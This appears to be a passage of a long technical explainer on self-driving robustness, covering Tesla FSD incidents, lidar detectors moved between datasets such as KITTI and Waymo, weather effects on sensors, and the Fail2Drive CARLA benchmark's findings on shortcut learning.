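Both incidents predate version 12, and it is unknown whether current versions still make such mistakes. A new video of a Tesla ignoring a billboard would prove little, because the old software presumably ignored most billboards too. Finding out would require running the same test on each version, with many pictured signs, moons and real signals.

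There is better evidence that FSD has kept making the opposite mistake. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations with FSD engaged, including driving through red lights and driving against the direction of traffic. It initially covered 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, with 23 injuries in total. These figures don't show how many of the cars misread a light and how many read it correctly and drove on anyway. But they are a reason not to fix the moon problem just by requiring more evidence before the car accepts something as a traffic light, since it would then miss more real ones.

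### The driver's part

A driver whose Tesla slows down for the moon can press the accelerator, and a driver who sees fog ahead can take over. In the nine crashes, the software failed and the driver didn't make up for it in time. The count leaves out the times FSD lost sight of the road and an attentive driver prevented a crash. So it makes little sense to compare nine crashes across three million supervised cars with the incidents of a driverless fleet.

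The driver also has to choose the conditions in which to use FSD. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA wrote that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain. Tesla's publicity has not made this clearer. NHTSA has asked the company to justify several statements, including Tesla's "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions," which he posted in reply to someone who had said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

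The NTSB warned about complacency after the Tempe crash, and it is a risk for Tesla owners too. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) points out that nobody has confirmed FSD was on.

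Tesla put a small number of driverless Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal, so if glare washes out the cameras, warning the passenger won't help, and the car has to slow down or stop safely on its own.

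## Object detectors moved to another country, season or time of day

Nobody has counted the Tesla drives that went well in glare, fog and dust, so we can't tell from the nine crashes how often the cameras fail in such conditions. Researchers can measure this kind of failure on recordings instead. They train a detector on labelled recordings from one place, run it on recordings from another, and compare its score with that of a detector trained on recordings from the second place.

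### From Karlsruhe to California

For years, researchers mostly tested their detectors on KITTI, a collection of about 15,000 scenes recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, all in clear weather and daylight. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues compared KITTI with four newer collections: Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, Lyft from Palo Alto, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and Waymo from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. All five contain lidar scans with a labelled 3D box around each car. The team trained two lidar detectors on each collection and tested them on the others.

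The detectors were scored by average precision. A detector assigns a confidence to each box it draws, and an engineer chooses the minimum confidence for a box to count. Lowering the minimum finds more cars but also lets in more false boxes. Average precision combines the results at all the different minimums into one number, where 100 is perfect. A score of 12 therefore doesn't mean that the detector found 12% of the cars.

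A detector called PointRCNN scored 85.3 on Waymo's recordings after training on Waymo's data, but 11.9 after training on KITTI. On KITTI, it scored 82.5 after training on KITTI and 13.1 after training on Waymo's data. These scores cover only the easiest cars to detect, those in plain view within 30 metres.

Detectors trained elsewhere found the cars in KITTI but drew inaccurate boxes around them. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the rule for how accurately a box must fit, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

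### The right place and the wrong size

In these tests, a car counts as found only if the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true boxes is above 0.7. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

The average car in KITTI is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high. In Waymo's data it is 4.80 metres long, 2.11 wide and 1.79 high. Suppose a detector from Karlsruhe meets an average Waymo car, gets its centre and direction exactly right, and draws a box of average Karlsruhe size. The small box lies entirely inside the true one, so

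IoU = (3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) / (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) = 9.64 / 18.13 = 0.53.

The car counts as missed, and the box as a false detection. Each dimension of the box is fairly close to the true one (81% of the length, 77% of the width and 85% of the height), but the errors multiply. Even the IoU from above, which ignores height, is only 0.62.

If the box has the right size but sits 80 centimetres too far forward, the IoU is 4.00 / 5.60, or 0.71, and the car counts as found. For a vehicle following behind, this error is worse than that of the undersized box, because it puts the rear bumper 80 centimetres too far away instead of 46.

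Wang and colleagues tested how much size mattered by giving each detected car its true dimensions, without moving or turning the box. The KITTI detector's score on Waymo's data rose from 11.9 to 77.1, recovering nearly nine tenths of what it had lost. Size explained less of the loss for some other pairs of datasets, and a detector trained on Lyft's data recovered under half of its loss on KITTI.

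A lidar scan usually covers only the near side of a car, so the detector has to use the cars in its training data to estimate where the far side is. *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports the same dependence on training data in detectors moved to a new dataset, which keep making predictions like those for the old one.

Differences in car size reduced the detectors' accuracy more than differences in the lidar scans did, although the scan differences are much easier to spot. Waymo's scans have about ten times as many lidar points per car as those in nuScenes, and a classifier could tell almost perfectly which collection a car's points came from.

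Some of the difference came from how the datasets were labeled, not from the roads. Waymo's labels put all kinds of vehicles in one class, while nuScenes labels some Ford F-Series pickups as trucks and Argoverse labels them as cars. The correct label for the same pickup can therefore depend on the dataset, which is a concept shift even if the traffic is the same.

### Correcting the sizes

The simplest repair is a hand-written rule. Engineers look up the average car size in both places and add the difference to every box the detector predicts. They can also resize the car boxes and the lidar points inside them in the old training scenes, then train the detector further on the altered scenes. Neither method needs labelled scenes from the new place. A third option is to label a few local scenes and continue training on those.

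The table shows the results of moving detectors from KITTI to Waymo's data. The share recovered is the gain from the repair divided by the gap in performance between the unrepaired detector and one trained on Waymo's data.

| Repair | 3D score | Share recovered | Score from above | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.9 | | 45.2 | |
| Add the size difference to each box | 16.2 | 6% | 86.1 | 91% |
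| Stretch the old scenes, using sizes from national car sales | 22.8 | 15% | 66.7 | 48% |
| Stretch the old scenes, using sizes from Waymo's data | 53.3 | 56% | 84.6 | 88% |
| Train further on 10 labelled local scenes | 70.9 | 80% | 87.4 | 94% |
| Train on Waymo's data from the start | 85.3 | | 90.1 | |

The hand-written rule nearly closes the gap in the score from above but barely improves the 3D score, so most of the remaining error is presumably in the height. On a flat road a planner rarely needs a car's exact height, so the score from above is probably the more relevant one for driving. The rule is unreliable, though. In the other direction, from Waymo's data to KITTI, it lowered the 3D score from 13.1 to 3.9. The detector had already shrunk its boxes slightly to fit KITTI's smaller cars, so subtracting the full difference made them too small.

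National sales figures are easy to obtain, but here they were a poor substitute for local measurements. The difference in average width is about 15 centimetres in the sales figures but 49 centimetres between the two collections. On Lyft's data, however, the sales figures worked almost as well as the collection's own averages, with a 3D score of 69.9 instead of 73.3. An engineer with only the sales figures couldn't have known in advance how well they would work.

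Only ten labelled scenes were needed to recover 80% of the lost performance. With 20, detectors first trained on Lyft's and Waymo's data matched one trained on 500 KITTI scenes alone. Such a small sample will contain plenty of ordinary cars but may not contain any trams or horse-drawn carriages. A detector can also fit so few scenes too closely. *Finetuning Pre-trained Model with Limited Data for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses about 100 local scans and guards against this by keeping the detector's internal representations close to the original ones.

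### Learning from its own labels

A company that has driven around a new city has thousands of local recordings, but no labels for them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, had the detector make the labels:

1. Train the detector on the old recordings while randomly stretching and shrinking the cars in them.
2. Run it on the new recordings and have it estimate the IoU of each of its own boxes.
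3. Keep boxes with an estimated IoU of at least 0.6 as labels, leave out those between 0.25 and 0.6, and treat everything below that as background.
4. Train on these labels, then produce new ones and merge them with the old. Drop a box that fails to reappear three times in a row.
5. Repeat, with gradually stronger random changes to the scenes so that the detector doesn't practise only on easy cars.

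The estimated IoU matters because a detector can be certain that something is a car and still draw a poor box around it.

A detector trained on its own labels can learn its own mistakes. When Yang and colleagues moved a detector from Waymo's data to KITTI without the random resizing in the first step, its 3D score rose only from 27.5 to 34.8, because its labels repeated the wrong car sizes. Random resizing alone, with no data from Germany, raised the score to 54.7. Resizing and self-labelling together raised it to 61.8, compared with 73.5 for a detector trained on KITTI. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the detector on cars of many sizes before using any German data. When the team also gave it the average German car size, it recovered almost all of the accuracy lost in the move.

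Later methods recover more. Zhao, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection*, used camera images during training to label distant cars that the lidar detector tends to miss. They also used image features and written descriptions from a vision-language model as a common reference between the two places, since a car's picture changes less from one collection to another than its lidar points do. Their comparison gives these 3D scores for one detector, with the share of the loss recovered in brackets:

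| Move | No repair | ST3D | Zhao and colleagues | Trained locally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo to KITTI | 22.0 | 64.8 (71%) | 72.7 (84%) | 82.5 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 37.2 | 70.9 (74%) | 78.1 (90%) | 82.5 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 21.5 | 23.0 (9%) | 27.0 (32%) | 38.6 |

The last move, to nuScenes, is the hard one. Even a detector trained on nuScenes itself scores only 38.6. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams and produces sparse scans. Yang and colleagues found that detectors adapt much better to denser scans than to sparser ones. Car size isn't the main problem, since the average cars in the two datasets are fairly similar.

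Self-training is still in use, for example in *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (2026), which uses ST3D as its second stage. But a detector can't correctly label objects if it has no class for them. A new country may have auto-rickshaws, which the detector will label as cars or miss, and it will then train on those mistakes. *From Dataset to Real-world* (2025) therefore combines adaptation to a new place with learning from a few labelled examples of each new class.

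Wang, Yang, Zhao and their colleagues score the repaired detectors in the new place, but their main comparisons don't retest them in the old one. Accuracy there would probably fall, because a detector adjusted to draw boxes 4.80 metres long will be as wrong about cars in Karlsruhe as the original was in California, again with an IoU of 0.53. A company could avoid this by keeping a separate detector for each region, but it would then have to test every update several times. Training on a range of sizes should do less harm, since it doesn't replace one fixed expected size with another.

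### From countryside to city, from day to night

A detector score doesn't measure driving performance. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested small end-to-end models that use only camera images. The test was closed-loop because the simulator redraws real recordings from the simulated car's new position as it moves.

The study varied five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. The basic training set was 14 recordings of a dry summer's day in the countryside, with cars. Each network then drove in 15 other combinations of these factors. A run lasted at most 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds, and succeeded if no failure ended it early.

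The simplest networks learned from these recordings alone. For others, Mallak and Maalouf added a large image model (DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2) already trained on an enormous collection of pictures. They left that model unchanged and trained only a small driving network on its output.

| Network | Average success in new conditions | Computing time per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 36.9% | |
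| Convolutional | 40.4% | About 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer with 16 successive images | 49.2% | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer with DINO | 84.0% | About 40 ms |
| Vision transformer with CLIP | 86.4% | About 67 ms |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. It beat the older designs, but the image models helped far more. BLIP-2 had the best score but is too slow for driving, since a car at 30 mph would travel 32 metres before the network had processed one image. DINO scored less than five points lower and is almost 60 times as fast.

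On average across the networks, success fell by 31 points from countryside to city and by the same amount from day to night. It fell by about 10 points with animals instead of cars, about 7 in light rain, and about 10 from summer to autumn. It fell by 85 points from autumn to spring, but that drop may have little to do with the seasons, because the autumn network that the study describes had learned from a single recording.

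The effects of combined changes didn't simply add up. Moving to the city and to night together lowered performance by 29 points, slightly less than either change alone. Going from spring to summer and from day to night lowered it by 81. The plain vision transformer fell from 100% in its training conditions to 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three, so the first change caused most of the drop. The version with BLIP-2 scored 89%, 88% and 90% after one, two and three changes.

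With BLIP-2, success in the city was 60.6% on a dry summer's day, 80.7% in the rain and 84.8% at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that some changes partly cancel out, for example because street lighting makes edges in the city stand out at night. But it's hard to see why rain would make a city easier to drive in. More likely, the dry daytime recordings came from more difficult streets, in which case the comparison measures the route as well as the weather.

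The averages for one, two and three changes have a similar problem, because they cover different sets of conditions. The study also reports that a network trained on winter snow succeeded 98% of the time after a single change, compared with 65% for one trained in summer, and recommends snow training on that basis. But only one of the 15 conditions differs from the snow-training set by a single factor. It has animals instead of cars in the same snowy countryside, which is one of the milder changes. The summer network's figure covers five conditions, including the city and the night.

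### What more varied recordings bought

More recordings of the same kind helped a little. With 14 summer recordings instead of five, the vision transformer's average success in new conditions rose from 52.4% to 57.2%. (The study advertises a gain of 11.8 points, but that compares 14 summer recordings with five from spring.)

Varied training data helped more, at least in the city. The team trained the BLIP-2 version on summer days in the countryside, then added summer nights there, then summer days in the city.

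| Test condition | Countryside by day | Plus countryside by night | Plus city by day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countryside, summer day (the original conditions) | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| City, summer day, rain | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| City, summer day, rain, animals | 84.8% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Countryside, summer night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Countryside, winter day, snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

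City recordings made in dry weather raised success in the rainy city by more than 12 points. Night recordings didn't help at night when the other road users were animals. Each condition had 100 runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Performance in the original conditions fell by less than two points. This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether a repair harms performance in the old place. The result is encouraging, but unlike the repairs above, this method trained the network on old and new conditions together throughout. A team that continued training only on city recordings could see a much larger loss.

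### Lidar, cameras and radar in bad weather

Most cars in Wang's comparison drove in fair weather, and the detectors used only lidar. *RADE-Net* (2026), which proposes a radar-only detector, collects published 3D scores for finding sedans with different sensors. These are four of them:

| Sensors | Network | Normal weather | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
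| Lidar | TED-S | 74.3 | 45.7 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| Camera and lidar | TED-M | 77.2 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 36.3 |
| Camera and radar | DPFT | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Radar | RTNH | 49.9 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 44.5 |

Lidar scores far higher than radar in normal weather but loses half its score in heavy snow, while radar loses about a tenth. Adding a camera to the lidar detector raised its score by three points in normal weather but didn't raise it in heavy snow. Radar scores slightly higher in fog than in normal weather. The fog can't have caused this, so the foggy recordings probably contain easier scenes, as with the rainy city.

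The result depends on more than the types of sensor used. In sleet, EchoFusion scored 14.2 and DPFT scored 51.6, although both networks use a camera and radar.

Lidar can still be useful in a storm. In *RAF* (2026), adding lidar to a detector that already had cameras and radar raised its bird's-eye-view score in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera to lidar and radar sometimes helped, but sometimes made the result worse because rain or snow in the image acted as noise. This partly supports Elon Musk's argument that an extra sensor can mislead the software, though here that sensor was the camera.

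None of the four rows uses a camera alone, so the comparison can't put a number on Tesla's approach.

### Whether a missed car changes the driving

Average precision gives every labelled car the same weight, so a parked car behind a hedge counts as much as one braking directly ahead. A detector could improve its score by finding more parked cars behind hedges while missing more cars braking ahead. The score also treats a box that is too small the same as one that is too large by the same amount. A planner that uses the small box may pass a parked pickup with 25 centimetres less room than it calculated, while one that uses the large box may make the car wait at a gap it could have fit through.

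How a detector's misses are spread over time also matters. Suppose one detector makes ten scans a second and misses any given car in 20% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the car for half a second is about 1 in 3,000, and software that tracks the car's earlier positions can fill the gaps. Suppose a second detector misses one car in five in every scan because the car has an unfamiliar shape. Tracking can't help then, because there are no earlier positions to use. Both detectors find 80% of the cars in each scan on average, so they get the same score on a test that scores single scans.

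Uber's crash in Tempe shows that a car can also drive badly even when its detector would score well on some measures. A benchmark that scored only the position of the bounding box might have counted the woman as detected almost until the impact, even though the software kept mispredicting her path.

The driving simulation of Mallak and Maalouf doesn't fill this gap, because it has no detector and so can't connect a missed object to a failure. It also covers only 6.7 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a car to get through one junction. To connect missed objects to failures, a test would have to run a complete driving system in closed loop, remove particular detections, and record which removals led to a collision or a needless stop.

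Wang and colleagues also limited their tests to cars within 70 metres. A car whose computer reacts within half a second needs about 65 metres to stop when braking hard from 60 mph, so the tests barely cover freeway speeds. For cars 50 to 70 metres away, the detector trained on KITTI scored 12.0 on Waymo's data, and even the one trained on Waymo's data scored only 41.1.

The cross-country scores also cover only cars, but the people hurt in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica were on foot. Pedestrians average 1.76 metres tall in KITTI and 1.75 metres in Waymo's data, so correcting for size would do little for a detector that misses pedestrians in a new country. The large recoveries in the scores for cars are no evidence that the detector would find pedestrians.

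## Fail2Drive: one altered object on an otherwise identical route

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests the driving itself, whereas a detector's score doesn't show whether a missed object affects the driving. The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, the standard simulator for academic research on closed-loop driving. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and destination. One is an ordinary CARLA route, and the other contains a change that was absent from the models' training, such as a deer crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. If a car handles the first route and crashes on the second, the change is very probably the reason.

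Researchers who use CARLA usually test their models on the same kinds of scenario they trained them on, with the same few objects, so a high score may reflect memorized scenes. Fail2Drive adds 17 new kinds of scenario in four groups.

| Group | Example of a change | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New behaviour | Trucks or hay bales block the whole road | Stop and wait |
| Steering around unfamiliar obstacles | A construction site has lost its cones | Steer around it |
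| Braking for altered objects | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | Brake |
| Changes to ignore | A construction site stands beside the car's lane | Drive on normally |

The routes are short, averaging 219 metres, so a failure can usually be traced to a single event. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenarios or objects, but allow pretraining on other data.

### Driving score, success rate and their harmonic mean

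CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car completes in time and without an infraction. A car that hits one vehicle and then reaches its destination gets a driving score of 60, but the run counts as a failure.

Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) in a harmonic mean:

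HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers. It is zero whenever the success rate is zero, even if the car drove most of the way.

SimLingo, an end-to-end model that uses one front camera, had a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3% on the familiar routes:

2 × 82.6 × 79.3 / (82.6 + 79.3) = 80.9

On the altered routes, the two numbers were 71.7 and 55.0%:

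2 × 71.7 × 55.0 / (71.7 + 55.0) = 62.2

The 18.7-point difference is 23.1% of 80.9, and Fail2Drive reports all its drops as relative changes of this kind. SimLingo's success rate alone fell by 24.3 points, or 30.6%.

### The results for seven learned models

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each model three times and averaged the scores.

| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Change | HM, familiar | HM, altered | Change |
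| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
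| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |

The success rate fell by 22.8% on average, or about 15 percentage points. Orion had the smallest relative drop but succeeded on only 46% of the altered routes, while TransFuser++ had about twice the relative drop and still succeeded on 61%. SimLingo had a large drop even though it builds on a pretrained vision-language model.

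The four stronger models' scores depended heavily on the type of change to the route. The table gives the harmonic mean on the altered routes, with the difference from the familiar routes in brackets.

| Model | New behaviour | Steering around obstacles | Braking for altered objects | Changes to ignore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiP-AD | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 82.3 (+4.1%) |
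| SimLingo | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) |
| TransFuser++ | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 36.7 (−59.7%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |
| Average change | −53.6% | −33.6% | −7.2% | −4.4% |

The drop for new behaviour probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. In most of that group's scenarios, the familiar route is the same road with no obstacle. Stopping and waiting at a blocked road is harder than driving along an empty one, even for a driver who has done both before. The steering and braking groups allow a fairer comparison, because their familiar routes mostly contain an ordinary version of the same problem.

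### Strange animals and ordinary trucks

The models coped fairly well when a familiar scene contained an odd-looking object. Gerstenecker and colleagues put snow, stickers and other coverings on stop signs, and three of the four stronger models drove as before. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

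HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian, and to brake for it, if it had long, humanlike legs. They handled deer and zebras better than pigs and crocodiles, which they often missed or misclassified. HiP-AD even drew its bounding box around the animal's legs. Legs work well as a cue in CARLA because pedestrians are normally the only things with legs that cross the road.

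Ordinary objects in an unfamiliar scene caused more trouble. In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road for 60 seconds and then disappear. Trucks and vans are common in CARLA, but the training scenarios always left a way past an obstacle. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++'s fell by 26.7%, the smallest drop of the four, but it still didn't stop reliably.

In another scenario, a few people walk along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo fell from 98.5 to 19.7 and had collisions in 87% of runs. The model can describe its driving in words, and it often reported following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It slowed down but got too close, and hit the pedestrians when they paused.

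The hardest test was a wall across the road. Four of its five versions showed a full-size photograph of a road, and the fifth showed bricks. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo steered along the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in it. At another wall, it reacted to the obstacle but tried to change lanes and crashed.

The models also failed at the brick wall, so the photograph can't be the whole explanation. A photograph doesn't hide a wall from lidar, yet TransFuser++, which had lidar data, neither detected the wall nor reacted to it. A learned model has to learn how to respond to lidar echoes, and TransFuser++'s training scenarios hadn't taught it to stop for a flat surface across the road. A hand-written rule to brake for any large solid object in the car's path could have stopped the car, though it would also cause false alarms, as Uber's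 engineers feared in Tempe.

### Cones as a shortcut

In CARLA's standard construction scenario, traffic cones, a warning sign and an obstruction appear together. The rules "change lanes when there are cones" and "change lanes when something blocks the lane" therefore lead to the same action. Imitation learning trains a model to copy that action, whichever cue the model uses. If the cones are easier to use, the model may never learn to check whether the lane is free.

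Fail2Drive separates the two cues. PlanT 2.0 is the clearest case because the simulator gives it the objects' true positions, so it doesn't have to detect them.

| Scene | Cones | Obstacle in the lane | Right action | PlanT 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard construction site | Yes | Yes | Steer around it | Does so every time |
| Same site without cones | No | Yes | Steer around it | Never succeeds |
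| Construction site beside the lane | Yes | No | Drive on | Swerves |
| Mailbox on the centre line | No | No | Drive on | Swerves |

When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to zero. The model also swerved around a site that wasn't in its way. The first failure alone could mean only that the altered site was harder to pass, but together the two suggest that the cones, not the blocked lane, triggered the manoeuvre. The mailbox fits this explanation too, because it stood about where a cone would stand.

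Other models used different shortcuts. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign and fell from 33.2 to zero without it. It already did badly at the standard site, so its drop is less striking than PlanT's. SimLingo fell from 75.7 to 56.1. Lidar may explain the difference between TransFuser++ and SimLingo, since Gerstenecker and colleagues think TransFuser++ had learned the pattern of lidar points that a standard construction site produces.

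A similar failure occurred at junctions. In CARLA's training scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the right of way from the self-driving car. When an ordinary car took it instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions, although the other car's movement should have been enough warning.

A shortcut can also make a car too cautious. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower when irrelevant objects appeared, but they usually completed the route, so the scores for changes that a car should ignore stayed high. These changes include advertisements and bus stops that show a running child or a red light, much like the billboard with a stop sign that Melanie Mitchell discussed. The high average suggests that the models seldom failed because of such pictures, but Gerstenecker and colleagues don't give separate scores for them.

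Only a few routes test each particular change. The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of scenario, about six pairs per kind, and a specific alteration such as removing the cones may appear in only one or two. A fall from 100 to zero on so few routes shows that the model can fail completely, but not how often it would fail at other sites without cones.

### Why perception can't be the whole cause

PlanT 2.0 is given the true object positions, yet it had the largest relative drop of the seven models, which suggests that the failures did not come only from perception. It braked well for altered objects, where accurate positions probably helped, but did badly at new behaviour and at steering around obstacles.

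TransFuser++ also failed after perceiving an obstacle correctly. On one blocked road, it drew a box around the vehicle in front and then planned to drive on at full speed. As in Tempe, the system located the obstacle in time but planned the wrong response.

The opposite happened with badly parked cars. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted a box at the usual parking angle for a car that stood at a different one, yet they sometimes steered around the car safely. These boxes would have scored lower in a detector test, as boxes of the wrong size did in Wang and colleagues' test.

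Perception did cause some failures, though. TransFuser++ drew no box around some large, unfamiliar obstacles that were obvious in its lidar data. On routes with such obstacles, its harmonic mean was 22.8, while the other three models scored between 11 and 12. PlanT 2.0 was among those three, so accurate positions didn't solve the problem there either. Many of the obstacles came from the same collection as CARLA's original objects, so a difference in visual style is an unlikely explanation.

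PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ are different networks, so comparing them can't show how much of the performance loss came from perception and how much from planning. Giving one model the true positions of objects while keeping its planner unchanged would be more informative.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) added separate detectors to unchanged driving models, along with hand-written rules that check each planned path before the car follows it. If the rules reject every path, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, steering around the obstacle or reversing. The additions improved three models on both familiar and altered routes, mostly by preventing collisions. Better detection mainly helped with pedestrians and animals that the original model had missed, whereas recovery planning brought the largest gains in the new-behaviour group. This is consistent with perception and planning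 both failing, in different scenes. Some of the prevented collisions ended with the car stopped and unable to continue, which is safer but still counts as a failed route.

### A rule-based driver with the answers

PDMLite-F2D, a rule-based driver, had by far the smallest loss. Its harmonic mean fell from 96.3 to 94.6, or 1.7%, and it succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes. The comparison is unfair in two ways, however, so this result does not show that hand-written rules cope better.

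The driver reads the true state of the simulator, so it doesn't need to recognise a pig or a wall from sensor data. PlanT 2.0 had similar help and still failed, so this advantage alone doesn't explain the result. More importantly, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended an existing driver, PDM-Lite, to handle the new scenarios, so the altered routes were not a changed environment for its rules. They built the extended driver partly to show that the routes are solvable, and its high score shows that they are. A fairer test would run the original PDM-Lite on the altered routes, but Fail2Drive doesn't include that score.

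Two other experiments suggest that rules would do much worse without this preparation. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive until it collided, then calculated what the original PDM-Lite would have done at each moment in the two seconds before the collision. About 30% of PDM-Lite's plans would also have led to a collision. It mainly responds to danger by braking fully along a fixed route, which doesn't prevent a collision if there is too little room to stop. Some of these collisions may already have been unavoidable, but a small sideways movement would have prevented others.

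In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a different rule-based planner that had to rely on a perception model. It succeeded on 27 of 62 ordinary CARLA routes, while the learned model AutoMoT succeeded on 39. They had chosen 18 of the 62 routes because AutoMoT did poorly on them, which should have favoured the rule-based planner.

### How far a simulator can go

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world, and they don't claim that their scores carry over to real roads. Calling it necessary is reasonable for a model trained in CARLA, but less convincing for a system trained on real recordings, which might fail in CARLA simply because the pictures look artificial.

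CARLA also makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn because its construction sites look much the same every time. A company that records millions of miles will see sites with missing cones, fallen signs and badly parked trucks. Fail2Drive shows that an end-to-end model can drive well on familiar routes while relying on the wrong cue, but not how often commercial systems do so. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, for example, but there is no public evidence that a missing cone or sign was the reason.

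A company could run the same kind of test on its own recordings by removing the cones from a scene or moving them to the next lane, and then checking whether the planned path changes when it should.

### Later results, with and without retraining

Gerstenecker and colleagues keep a public leaderboard for Fail2Drive, and other teams have since published higher scores. Most of the figures below come from a comparison in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the last row comes from Zhong and colleagues.

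| Model | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Change in HM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −12.9% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −12.2% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −22.7% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −16.0% |
| RoG-DAgger | 80.0% | 66.0% | −12.5% |

The best success rate on altered routes has risen from 61% to 75%, but better driving in general hasn't closed the gap between altered and familiar routes. BridgeDrive, which has the highest success rate on altered routes in the table, fails on one in four of them, compared with only one in 20 familiar routes.

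The most useful result on retraining comes from RoG-DAgger. Zhong and colleagues let SimLingo drive on CARLA's standard training routes, where it made its own errors. A modified version of PDM-Lite took over after an infraction, or shortly before a collision it could still prevent, and provided examples of better driving. The team collected about 51,000 of these examples and retrained SimLingo on three parts new data to one part old.

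None of the examples came from Fail2Drive, but success on the altered routes still rose from 55% to 66%. The retrained model slowed down and stopped for completely blocked roads, where the original often kept its speed and crashed. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general response to an obstructed path. Performance on familiar routes hardly changed. The success rate rose slightly and the driving score fell by 2.4 points.

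Part of the improvement may come from a newer vision-language model. The team had also swapped one into SimLingo, but compared its Fail2Drive results with those of the original version. The swap made almost no difference on ordinary CARLA routes, though it could still have mattered on the altered ones.

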